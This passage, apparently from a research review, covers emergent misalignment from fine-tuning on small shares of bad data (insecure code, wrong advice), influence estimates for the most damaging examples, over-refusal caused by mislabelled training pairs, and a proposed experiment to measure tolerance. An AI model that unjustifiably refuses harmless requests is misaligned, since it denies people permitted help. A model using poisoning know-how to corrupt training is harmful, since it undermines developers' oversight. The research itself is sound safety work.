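| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong and correct health advice | Harmful answers to general questions | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure and secure code | Harmful answers to general questions | 75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Either of these mixtures | Activity of the "toxic persona" feature | 5% |
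| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong and correct finance or legal advice | Harmful answers to general questions | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Insecure and secure code | Harmful answers to general questions | None up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code and ordinary chat | Harmful answers to questions in a code-like format | 5% |

For contrast pairs, this suggests testing a model on prompts like the ones the generator gets wrong. If most of the invalid pairs are about phone tracking, a general over-refusal test with only one question about phones could easily miss the effect.

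### Which examples do the damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether some bad examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then estimated each example's influence by comparing its training gradient (the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters) with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely.

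Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference to the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Training on only a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced roughly the full effect. This 5% is not comparable with the 5% in the table, because there the other 95% of the data was good.

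The most damaging examples are hard to recognise by reading, which is a problem for a developer who has limited time and wants to check them first. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the link was only moderate. A guard model's harmfulness scores were less useful than the influence estimates for finding the most damaging examples.

The most influential examples also differ between models. For career and education advice, the correlation between two models' influence scores was sometimes negative, but it was 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. A list of the worst examples for one model may therefore be of little use for another.

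### The missing experiment

These shares can't be used as error limits for contrast pairs, because the researchers used deliberately bad answers, and all the bad answers in a set pushed the model in a similar direction. A refusal to help someone find a lost phone is unhelpful but not malicious, so training on it may cause over-refusal without emergent misalignment. A harmful request paired with a real harmful answer is more like the data in these studies. But if a safety-trained model writes the responses, it may refuse the harmful request even when the label is "answer", and the wrong label would then do little harm.

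An experiment that measured the tolerance could work as follows:

1. Have people check several thousand machine-written counterfactual pairs. Keep the valid pairs, and keep the generator's real mistakes separately.
2. Build training sets of equal size in which 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the pairs are real mistakes. Use separate sets for harmless requests labelled "refuse" and harmful requests labelled "answer".
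3. Make two versions of each set, one with the mistakes spread across topics and one with them concentrated in a single topic.
4. For each set, make a smaller one without the mistakes, to separate the effect of bad pairs from the effect of having fewer good ones.
5. Fine-tune the same model on every set, then measure how often it refuses new harmless requests and answers new harmful ones. Report the results separately for requests that resemble the mistakes.

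The responses should follow the stored labels and be worded consistently. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that stock refusal phrases in training responses contribute to over-refusal, while training only on the reasons for refusing reduces it. If the mislabelled pairs contained more stock phrases than the valid ones, the experiment could not separate the effect of the wrong labels from the effect of the phrases. The experiment should also use ordinary fine-tuning, because training the model to match a frozen copy could hide the effect of bad responses.

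One training run per set would not be enough to compare two sets. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three of their training recipes with a different random seed, refusals on *XSTest* changed by up to 8 percentage points. For refusals of harmless boundary prompts at the end of training, the standard deviation between runs was at most about 2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, measuring the difference between two sets to within 2 points at 95% confidence would take about eight runs per set.

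The tolerance would be the largest share of invalid pairs that raises neither over-refusal nor harmful compliance by more than a preset limit, such as 2 points. It would probably differ between the two kinds of mistake, and it should be lower when the mistakes are concentrated in one topic that the test covers.
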